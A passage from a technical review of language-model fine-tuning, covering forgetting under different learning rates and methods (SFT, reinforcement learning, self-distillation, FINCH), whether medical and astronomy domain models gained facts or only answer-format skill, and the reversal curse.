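where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the theory allows some forgetting at any learning rate. A related result says that the largest safe step is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{s}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the damage a developer will accept and $s$ is the average number of "hard" tokens per example, meaning tokens to which the model gives a low probability. With four times as many hard tokens, the safe step is half as large. A bare label contains few hard tokens, which may be why the shopping model tolerated the higher rate.

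They also tested TALR, a method that makes hard tokens count for less. It multiplies each token's loss by $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token and $\tau$ controls the strength of the effect. If $\tau = 1$, a token with a probability of 1% counts for a hundredth of its normal loss. At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8% to 54.2%. Lowering the learning rate helped more than TALR did, leaving the general score well above 50.2%.

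### The rival explanation: training on other people's answers

Other researchers attribute forgetting to the source of the training answers. SFT trains a model on answers written by people or by another model, and these may be unlike anything the model being trained would write. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it writes during training. The usual form is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it strengthens answers the model could already produce, so the model's behaviour changes less.

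In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning matched or nearly matched the gains from SFT on most target tasks and caused no noticeable loss on other tasks, while SFT caused severe forgetting. Many reinforcement learning runs include a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most cases, so the penalty does not explain why the models kept their old abilities. Training on correct answers that the original model had written in advance did not prevent forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

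To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues treat both methods as ways of moving the model's output distribution $\pi_\theta$ towards an ideal distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\text{SFT: minimise } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{RL: minimise } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

SFT penalises a model for giving a low probability to any good answer, so the model spreads its probability to cover them all. Reinforcement learning penalises it for producing answers that the ideal model would not, so old answers that are still good are not penalised. A simulation represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves, and gave the model a separate curve for each. Once the model had learned the new task, SFT had reduced its overlap with the old curve by 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, while reinforcement learning had left the old curve largely intact. When the model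 had only one curve to cover both, reinforcement learning did slightly worse, reducing the overlap by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for SFT. The explanation therefore works only if a language model can adjust its answers to the new task separately from its other behaviour.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, but an organisation may have only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to train on-policy from such examples, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher:

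1. The student receives a question $x$ and writes its own answer $\hat y$.
2. The teacher receives the same question together with the example answer $y^*$.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the training procedure compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token, and moves the student's towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's, and the process repeats with the next questions.

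The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. Suppose the question is which protein carries the invented drug zelmarin, and the student begins its answer with "Albumin". The teacher has "transthyretin" in its prompt, so it gives that word a high probability at the same position, and training raises the student's probability for it. The student can learn a fact this way even if it never writes the right answer by chance. But the teacher must also score the rest of a sentence that began with the wrong protein, and its guidance there may be poor.

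The method relies on the teacher using the example well while staying close to the original model. On tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with the example answer in its prompt. With the example, its output distribution was also closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than that of a model trained with SFT (1.26).

Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on tool use, chemistry and medical questions. The models learned each skill better with SDFT than with SFT, and SDFT caused no significant loss of general abilities. One model also learned all three skills in turn with SDFT, whereas with SFT it lost much of each skill when training moved to the next. To test new facts, they used questions about natural disasters in 2025. The model trained with SFT answered 80% of these fully correctly and the one trained with SDFT answered 89%, close to the 91% that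 the original model achieved with the right article in its prompt. Continued pretraining on the articles led to only 9%. They measured the loss of general abilities only after training on the skills, so these results don't show whether SDFT can teach facts without forgetting.

SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On chemistry, it beat SFT by seven points at 14 billion parameters and by four at 7 billion, but did worse at 3 billion.

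*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theory of why the method causes less forgetting. In its mathematical model of reasoning, an example answer acts as a hint that confines the changes to a few steps, while SFT makes the student copy the teacher's whole path. As SFT continues, the probability of old correct paths falls towards zero if they conflict with the new task. The theory is less informative about old knowledge that doesn't conflict with the new material, which is most of what an organisation would want to protect.

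### Is on-policy training necessary?

Neither set of experiments ruled out better SFT settings. Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each baseline only for the new task. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but did not produce the same gain, even after ten passes. However, they compared only two rates, one ten times the other, so they could have missed a good setting in between.

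Joshi and colleagues reran parts of both studies. When they taught a model chemistry and then tool use, SFT with gentler settings for tool use preserved the chemistry about as well as SDFT did. In the worst case of forgetting that Chen and colleagues reported, a different SFT setting matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model must train on its own answers to avoid forgetting.

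SDFT still worked over a wider range of learning rates than SFT and did better on the bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. With losses limited to 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3, but the two methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use. SDFT could also cause severe forgetting when the researchers chose its settings for the new task alone. On-policy training seems to make good settings easier to find, and on some tasks it improves the best available compromise between learning the new task and keeping other knowledge.

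### A case where the lower rate did more damage

A lower learning rate does not always protect old abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 14B that had only been pretrained on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. Before this training, the model followed 64.2% of the instructions in a standard test. After one pass through the data, its score fell to 54.3% at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and to 40.5% at $10^{-5}$. The model also learned less mathematics at the lower rate, scoring 82.2% on a set of 500 problems, compared with 90.5% at the higher rate.

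The low score seems to come from stopping training too early. At the higher learning rate, instruction following fell at first and then recovered, reaching 68.9% after eight passes. The model's answers became much longer early in training and shortened again as its scores improved. Ren and colleagues think the model first copied the length of the worked solutions and only later learned to reason with them. A lower learning rate would prolong the early period of low scores, and after a second pass at that rate the score had risen only to 41.6%.

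More training does not always help. Performance fell broadly, even in mathematics, after sixteen passes at twice the usual learning rate without lowering the rate over time. Safety also got worse in the runs where everything else recovered. Long worked solutions differ from short factual answers, but the result shows that testing one early checkpoint at a low learning rate can be misleading.

### Adding general text, and adding domain text earlier

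The choice of training data matters as well. Developers usually add replay to protect old abilities, but Kotha and Liang found that it can also help a model predict the new material. In their best case, a company using replay with 10 million tokens of documents would do as well as one with 18.7 million tokens and no replay.

The researchers who called replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting also tested a more drastic change, mixing the specialised text into pretraining as a small share of the data before fine-tuning on it as usual. They used three collections, of chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, each with about 300 million tokens. Their main models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. At a share of 5%, the model trained on each collection about 33 times before fine-tuning.

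Compared with fine-tuning alone, this lowered the final loss on unseen text by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. Ordinary pretraining needed up to 1.75 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. With a 2% share, accuracy rose by up to 6 points on a mathematics test and up to 4 on a music theory test. The models also forgot less general text during fine-tuning. They already predicted the specialised text fairly well when fine-tuning started, so they needed less further training. Adding replay to ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the advantage at any proportion tested.

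Most organisations can't use this method because they fine-tune models that someone else has pretrained. The method also costs more at the start, although a smaller specialised model is cheaper to run. In one comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained this way had to generate about a trillion tokens before it became cheaper overall than a fine-tuned model three times its size. For a company that has already chosen a model, the experiments mainly show that forgetting depends on how much the model still has to learn when fine-tuning begins.

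### Do gentle settings work for facts the model lacks?

That dependence is also the main weakness of the view. Most of its evidence comes from skills that the models already partly had. Qwen 2.5 7B could solve 42% of the tool-use problems before training, so it may only have needed to use that ability more reliably. A model that has never seen the name zelmarin must form a new link in its weights, which may take larger changes. The theory from Lin, Wang and colleagues supports this concern, since unfamiliar names and figures are hard tokens, and more hard tokens mean a smaller safe step.

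*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning on news from after the models' training cutoffs. Three models answered at most 1.5% of the questions correctly before training.

| Model | News after SFT | News after SDFT | General score before | After SFT | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36.8% | 10.3% | 64.4% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
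| Qwen3 4B | 35.5% | 7.8% | 62.0% | 54.7% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 5.8% | 66.0% | 60.5% | 65.1% |

SDFT learned very little here, although it had reached 89% on the natural disasters. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answers a student model writes on an unfamiliar subject. Their variant keeps the teacher but has both teacher and student follow the example answer instead of the student's, and it learned about as much news as SFT did. The learning rate could also explain SDFT's poor result, since each model used the same rate for every method. For the two Qwen models, that rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times the higher rate in the MedCalc experiments. The test therefore shows that SFT on unknown facts can do damage, but it doesn't show that the damage would also occur at a lower learning rate.

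Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, come closest to answering the objection. They taught models about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions for each, and compared ordinary SFT with several gentler methods. Their own method, FINCH, changes the learning rate during training. It relies on a limit on how much the loss on old material can rise in one step:

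$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the current loss on the new examples, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. With a fixed rate, the limit is highest at the start, when the new facts are least familiar. FINCH keeps the main term constant by setting $\eta = \kappa/\sqrt{L}$, where the developer chooses $\kappa$. Compared with its value at a loss of 1, the learning rate is half as large at a loss of 4 and twice as large at a loss of 0.25, up to a fixed maximum. Unlike TALR, FINCH gives every token its full weight.

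| Method | Qwen3 4B, author questions | Qwen3 4B, change in general score | Llama 3 8B, author questions | Llama 3 8B, change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT, small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 | 63.3% | −4.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The objection holds against a small fixed learning rate. With Qwen, the small rate protected general abilities but gained only about 12 of the 30 points that ordinary SFT gained (41%). But on MedCalc, the lower rate came within 2.4 points of the higher one. TALR did no better, probably because the unfamiliar tokens it gives less weight to include the facts.

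FINCH supports a broader form of the view, in which the schedule matters as well as the size of the learning rate. It taught the models as much about the authors as ordinary SFT did, with little or no average loss. Outside that average, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA still fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 for ordinary SFT, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

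The test was also fairly easy, since the models got more than half of the multiple-choice questions right before they had read anything about the authors. Prashant and colleagues measured retention with general exams, which might miss damage to facts about real authors. Those facts are the most likely to be damaged, because Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts interfere most with similar old ones. The results also don't cover fixed learning rates between the ordinary one and the small one, and one of those might have come closer to FINCH.

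A decisive experiment would teach a model several thousand facts about invented people or places with realistic names, using only facts the model never states correctly before training. Researchers would try a full range of learning rates, batch sizes, schedules and numbers of passes, for both SFT and SDFT. They would test the new facts with open questions, and also test general abilities and known facts about similar real people or places. They would then compare only the runs that had learned, say, 95% of the new facts. If some of those runs lost almost nothing, training choices would explain most of the forgetting. If even the best run lost ten points on similar facts, and training on facts the model already knew caused no such loss, the new facts would be the main cause.

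## Whether better scores in a specialist field show that facts were learned

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a medical or astronomy exam in three ways. The model may learn new facts, get better at stating facts it already had, or learn only how the test works, for example that it should answer with a single letter. The last two add no facts about the field, and they overlap because a model that can't answer in the expected form gets no credit for facts it already has.

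The explanations predict different results:

| Test | If the model learned new facts | If it draws on latent knowledge | If it learned the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the training text that postdate pretraining | Gain | No gain | Gain |
| Older facts missing from the fine-tuning data | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Original model given worked examples in its prompt | Fine-tuned model stays ahead | Lead shrinks | Lead disappears |

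### Medical models and the models they came from

Several groups have continued pretraining general models on biomedical articles and reported better results on medical exams. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these medical models with the general models they were built from, using 13 sets of multiple-choice questions that included medical licensing exams and nine subjects from MMLU.

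Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, and the best prompt for one model is often not the best for another. For each model and test, the researchers therefore tried 11 prompt layouts, each with ten sets of three worked examples, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on separate questions. They also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how much the difference between two models' scores could vary by chance, and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% range for that difference excluded zero.

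The medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost in both settings, with and without worked examples, and it was built from a model that did fairly badly on these tests.

Some of the ties may hide real gains, because the MMLU subjects have between 100 and 310 questions each, too few to detect a difference of two or three points. But small tests can't explain why losses were three times as common as wins. Part of the reason is that the medical models often failed to answer in the expected form. When the researchers restricted the models to the answer letters, losses fell to 14.7% and ties rose to 74.1%. Wins stayed at about 11%, though, so correcting the format didn't reveal any extra knowledge.

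### Why earlier papers had found gains

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison less carefully. They chose the best prompt for each medical model, gave the same prompt to the general model, and compared raw accuracy without checking whether the differences could be due to chance. In the tests without worked examples, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.4% to 70.5%.

The differences between prompts could be very minor. On one MMLU subject, the best layout for the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B had two asterisks on each side of the word "Question", then an equals sign. The best layout for its base model, Llama 2 70B, had three hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

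*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to ten medical language models from seven families and reviewed how the original developers had tested them. The developers of three families had not compared their models with the general models they were built from, and none of the developers had tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

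The extended study added questions about hospital notes, such as whether a statement follows from a note or what an abbreviation in it stands for. With three worked examples, the medical models won 26.7% of these comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. Clinical-Camel-70B's results show how much a test's format can matter. Without worked examples, it beat Llama 2 70B on seven of the eight sets of notes. Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, so without examples it could easily fail to give a usable answer. On the three sets with notes short enough to fit worked examples into the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B won none and lost two when the examples were included.

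The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions from the same test, using LoRA. This gives them equal practice with the format, so any remaining difference is more likely to reflect knowledge. The medical models now won 53.8% of the comparisons on knowledge questions and lost none, but their average lead was only 1.6 points. On hospital notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. BioMedGPT-LM-7B had lost 92.3% of its knowledge comparisons when prompted with three examples but won 75% of them after this fine-tuning, so its earlier losses can't have come mainly from missing medical knowledge.

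The 1.6-point lead is the best estimate here of what the biomedical text contributed. It may be small because there was little left to learn. Most of the medical models were trained on articles from PubMed, a public database, and general models' pretraining data often includes PubMed text. Medical models built from the newer Llama 3 also tended to win less often than those built from Llama 2, which is what we would expect if newer general models already contained more of this material. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning teaches facts that were absent from the pretraining data, such as those in a company's private documents.

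### Practice with multiple-choice questions

In *M-QALM*, Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) separated medical content from question format by fine-tuning some copies of Llama 2 7B on medical multiple-choice questions and others on medical questions with free-text answers. They then tested the copies on multiple-choice tests that were not used in training. Training on multiple-choice questions raised scores, but training on free-text answers did not, although both kinds of training data contained medical facts.

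The sizes of the gains also point to format. Averaged over 16 multiple-choice tests, including some that had supplied training questions, the four models scored as follows:

| Model | Before | After multiple-choice training |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 34.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.9% | 53.5% |
| Flan-T5 3B | 51.8% | 52.9% |

Random guessing would score 27.7%, so MPT began at chance and ended level with the best of the other models. MPT is unlikely to have known no medicine beforehand and then learned almost exactly as much as Llama 2 knew. The training more probably taught it to use the answer options. Flan-T5, which had already learned to follow many kinds of instruction, gained only about a point.

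Subramanian and colleagues think the multiple-choice training also taught medical facts. Many test questions had close counterparts in the training data, and their manual check suggested that these could explain about 60% of the improvement on unfamiliar tests. That would leave about 40% to be explained by familiarity with the format and better use of knowledge the model already had. These may also explain some of the 60%, since a model can do better on a question with a close counterpart without having learned the answer from it.

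### Astronomy models that failed, and later ones that succeeded

The AstroMLab group has reported both outcomes in astronomy. Its benchmark has 4,425 multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from review articles in the field. *AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested models further pretrained on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of astronomy papers. Each model was scored in two ways. One method compared the probabilities of the four answer letters before any supervised fine-tuning. In the other, the model explained and wrote its answer after supervised fine-tuning on about 30,000 conversations.

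| Original model | Letter probabilities, original → astronomy | Written answers, original → astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.3% → 44.3% | 50.3% → 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.0% → 71.9% | 72.9% → 61.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.9% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 64.7% |

The largest model gained two points when scored by letter probabilities but lost six when it took the test in conversation. Its letter-probability score was still 75.4% after supervised fine-tuning, so it had kept nearly all of its gain but become worse at answering in conversation. Pan and colleagues attributed this to the fine-tuning conversations, only a third of which were about astronomy.

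The group's next models did much better. *AstroMLab 3* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024) introduced an astronomy model with 8 billion parameters, and *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) added one with 70 billion. On a cleaned version of the benchmark with 3,846 questions, the smaller model scored 81.9%, compared with 75.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the larger one scored 89.0%, compared with 82.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. Sampling error on each score is only about 0.5 to 0.7 points, so chance can't explain either gain. The later astronomy models therefore don't follow the pattern from medicine. The gains that Han and colleagues reported after restating medical and financial documents many times are further exceptions.

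The successful models differed from the failures in several ways:

- They trained on the full text of about 250,000 papers, along with textbooks and Wikipedia articles, instead of parts of papers. They also went through this text at least twice, where the earlier models had made a single pass.
- The supervised fine-tuning of the 8B model used 8.8 million question-answer pairs generated from the papers. The earlier models had about 10,000 conversations on astronomy. Another language model had graded over 11 million pairs for accuracy, relevance and whether each made sense on its own, and the researchers kept only those with perfect scores.
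- The researchers averaged the weights of each finished model with those of Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama, which made up 25% of the smaller model and 15% of the larger one. This is called model merging.
- The 70B model also used replay, with a fresh sample of general web text in each pass.

The researchers made most of these changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed, but they did test merging separately. Merging with Meta's version raised the 8B model's exam score. To check whether Meta's version had supplied some astronomy, they fine-tuned the unmerged model on unrelated multiple-choice questions with the same output format. Its score became almost identical to the merged model's, which suggests that merging had mainly helped the model answer multiple-choice questions rather than added astronomy knowledge.

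This control explains the benefit of merging but not the six-point lead over Llama 3.1. To explain that lead, the researchers would have to give Llama 3.1 the same practice. It might not gain much, since Llama 3 8B scored between 72% and 74% whichever way Pan and colleagues tested it, which suggests that the format wasn't lowering its score.

It is harder to say how much of the lead came from new facts rather than latent knowledge. De Haan and colleagues kept the review articles behind the questions out of the training data, so the models couldn't memorise those articles. But the reviews summarise findings from many papers that were in the training data, and Llama's pretraining may have included some of the same papers. The larger model's supervised fine-tuning also included a big general dataset from Nvidia, so astronomy training is not the only difference between it and Llama.

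The 8B model's training included questions about the papers' titles, dates, first authors and identification numbers, so that users could refer to papers by number, but it still couldn't reliably name a paper's first author from its number. This suggests a limit on what the model learned. Findings that many papers repeat are easier to learn than such details, and Llama is also more likely to have partly known those findings before this training.

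### When test and training questions come from the same source

Many organisations generate questions from their own documents, train a model on most of the questions and test it on the rest. Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Industrial-Instruction* with 906 technical documents published by Panasonic. A language model wrote 13,557 multiple-choice questions, each with one or more correct options, and the researchers set aside 1,000 at random for testing. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no others. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 42.0%.

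A general model is less likely to have been trained on Panasonic's specifications than on medical textbooks, so some of this gain could well come from new facts. But the training questions also showed the models how to give their answers and what kind of wrong option the question writer tended to invent. One model, a version of Llama 3 8B, scored 0.7% before this training. Choosing a random combination of the five options would score about 3%, so the model must usually have failed to give a valid answer.

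The dataset allows a check on this. For 200 of the test questions, the language model writing them was told to ask something that the documents it was given could not help answer. If fine-tuning improves accuracy on these 200 questions as much as on the other 800, most of the gain probably comes from learning the format. The check is rough because another Panasonic document might contain the answer.

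### Following individual facts through training

An average exam score reflects both the facts a model gains and the facts it loses. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* tracked individual gains and losses in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each fact was the code for a medical term, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination of movement). Nobody can work out a code from the term's meaning, so a right answer almost always means the code was in the model's training data.

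The researchers first asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling, and counted the code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 800 terms, each in five wordings, and tested it after each of 20 passes. At the start, its most probable answer was correct for 2.8% of the terms. By the end, it had given the right code at least once for 71.9%. Its final accuracy may have been a little lower, because a code still counted if the model later got it wrong.

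| | Latent knowledge found | None found |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by pass 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Average time to learn | 2.9 passes | 11.4 passes |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of terms in a pass | 9.7% of terms in a pass |

To separate latent knowledge from how often a term or code appears in the medical literature, they used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long events take to happen:

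$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \cdots}$$

Here $h$ is the rate at which the model learns codes it has not yet learned, $h_0$ is the baseline rate at time $t$, and each $x$ is a property of the fact. For latent knowledge, $e^{\beta}$ was about 2.7. If the model learned 5% of the remaining codes without latent knowledge per pass, it would learn roughly 13% of otherwise similar codes with latent knowledge. The 2.7 is an average over the whole run, because the effect changed during training.

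Latent knowledge clearly speeds up learning, but it can't explain most of what this model learned. Going by the figures, the model had detectable latent knowledge of fewer than one term in ten, so about nine in ten of the codes it learned were ones it had never produced in 50 attempts. Fifty attempts will miss some weak knowledge, but probably not enough to reverse this result. Fine-tuning added facts here, at least in the sense that the model could state them when asked directly.

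A second experiment measured how much fine-tuning improves a model's recall of facts that are absent from the training data. The researchers trained the model on 400 codes for terms from biology and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong before training. Over 20 passes through the training data, it answered 22 of them (5.8%) correctly at least once, half of them by the third pass. Almost all the improvement was among the roughly 40 codes for which the researchers had found latent knowledge. The latent-knowledge explanation predicts this pattern, but the effect was small. It could be larger on an exam, where a model has latent knowledge of more of the answers.

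The model also lost facts. Of the 43 biology codes it knew before training, it got 24 wrong at least once during the run. Latent knowledge, measured in the same way, did not prevent these losses. So an exam score could stay flat while a model gained some facts and lost others.

### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

A multiple-choice exam tests only whether a model can recognise the right answer, and Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it. They fine-tuned four model families, using ten differently worded statements of each fact, and saw this order in all four. The gap between recognition and recall closed sooner in larger models, but it remained at the end of training in Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer could not tell from the loss alone whether a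 model could recall the facts.

Half the score on the recognition test came from accepting right answers and half from rejecting wrong ones, so a model that agreed with everything would get only 50%. The early success therefore reflects real learning.

Later training also affected recall and recognition differently. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall dropped sharply, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. When they replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Testing only whether the models accepted the new answer would not detect this.

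Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure figures. They could recognise but not recall some better-documented ones, and could do both for the best-documented. The researchers couldn't see or control what these models were trained on, so this evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with invented facts.

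### A test that would separate the explanations

A good test would use facts from after the original model's pretraining, since the model can't have learned them already. It would compare the original model with two fine-tuned copies, one trained on the specialist material and the other, a control, trained only on questions about an unrelated subject in the test's format. Each of the three would be tested with the prompt that worked best for it on separate questions, chosen from the same set of candidates.

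Suppose the scores were as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Questions | Original | Format only | Specialist material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from after pretraining | 30% | 36% | 58% |
| Older facts | 60% | 68% | 74% |

On the recent facts, 6 of the 28 points gained come from format and the other 22 from new facts. On the older facts, format accounts for 8 of the 14 points, and the other 6 could come from new facts or latent knowledge. The researchers could separate these two sources by sorting the older facts by whether the original model ever states them in repeated attempts, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

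They should also leave some of the recent facts out of the training material. If the specialist model also outscores the control on those, it has become better at guessing in its field, and the 22 points overstate what it learned. Asking every question both with and without answer options would show whether the model can recall the new facts or only recognise them.

A few hundred test questions would be enough to detect a gain of 22 points, but reliably detecting one as small as the 1.6 points in medicine could take several thousand.

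Earlier studies used parts of this design. Ovadia and colleagues tested models on events from after pretraining, and Jeong and colleagues chose prompts separately for each model. Han and colleagues came close to the format control by combining documents about stories with questions about medical records.

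## Whether learned facts carry over to related questions

A model can learn to repeat a fact, such as which protein carries the invented drug zelmarin, and still be unable to use it. Models can do well on reworded questions, but they often fail on reversed ones, such as which drug that protein carries, and do badly on questions that combine several new facts. It is still unclear whether the remedy is better training text or a different training method.

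### Reworded questions

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how well OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services taught facts to the companies' models. The researchers wrote one question for each fact and trained the models on it for up to 30 passes. Some facts came from news reports published after the models' training cutoffs, some described invented people, and others gave new names to functions in a programming library. The researchers then reworded the questions about the news and the people, and asked the models to write a line of code using each renamed function.

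Each cell below gives accuracy on the trained question and then on the new version.

| Model | News | Invented people | Renamed functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% → 98% | 100% → 89% | 100% → 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% → 66% | 99% → 35% | 100% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 56% | 91% → 19% | 94% → 6% |

GPT-4o mini answered nearly all the reworded news questions, so training on a single wording of a fact can be enough for a model to answer other wordings. GPT-4o, a larger model, answered just over half. This difference is hard to explain because OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service trains models. All three models mostly failed when they had to use a new function name in code instead of stating it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly stated that "chi2" had been renamed "chi_squared", but wrote "chi2_stat" in code.

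The models also applied learned facts to the wrong questions. One model learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When asked about 8 September 2030, it gave the same answer. The OpenAI models handled such changed dates correctly at most 10% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also asked questions that required two of the new facts, such as which of two invented people was heavier. Accuracy was between 34% and 37% before fine-tuning and between 29% and 39% afterwards. Random yes-or-no guesses would be right about half the time, so the models probably often declined to answer or replied in some other form.

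Google's Gemini 1.5 models learned almost none of the new facts, even when tested with the wording used in training. Wu and colleagues used the default settings, and a later study got much better results from one of the same models, so the poor results are more likely due to the settings than to the models.

In that later study, *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the training task. They split reports on seven recent events, including the 2024 Olympics, into 126 separate facts. They then turned each fact into a question with an answer, a sentence with a gap to fill, a French sentence to translate into English, or a sentence to convert into JSON, a structured data format. They trained each model on one of these tasks, then tested it on reworded questions and on broader questions that people had written to require some understanding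 of the fact.

The table averages the results for five models.

| Training task | Reworded questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 53% | 24% |
| Filling gaps | 34% | 15% |
| Converting to JSON | 20% | 16% |
| Translating | 16% | 12% |

Jan and colleagues highlight slightly different averages of 48% for question answering and 17% for translation. Most models scored between 5% and 10% on the reworded questions before training, so they learned very little from translation.

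Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much understanding each task demands. A simpler explanation is that a translation prompt already contains the fact, so the model can lower its loss by translating the names and figures without storing them. To answer a question or fill in a blank, it has to supply the missing information from its weights. An organisation that trains a model to summarise or reformat its documents should therefore not expect the model to remember their contents.

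After question-answer training, accuracy on reworded questions rose with model size, from 38% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 72% for one with 72 billion. But even the largest model was much less accurate on the broader questions.

### Reversed questions

The best-known failure of transfer is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023) found in GPT-3 and Llama. They fine-tuned the models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which described invented celebrities. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others.

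The largest GPT-3 model could name a celebrity from a description 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training, but 0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact, all in the original order, did not help, and neither did including other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders.

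The training loss may explain why a model that learns a fact in one direction can fail to answer the reverse question. A sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name trains the model to predict her film from her name, but the loss for that sentence doesn't reward predicting her name from the film. A reader would infer the reverse link, but the model needs separate weight changes to learn it.

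Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the reversal curse in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training data stated these facts in each order.

Changing the training method can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on one reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. The paper's new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly improved performance on reversals by training models on each text twice, once normally and once with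 the word order reversed but names left intact.

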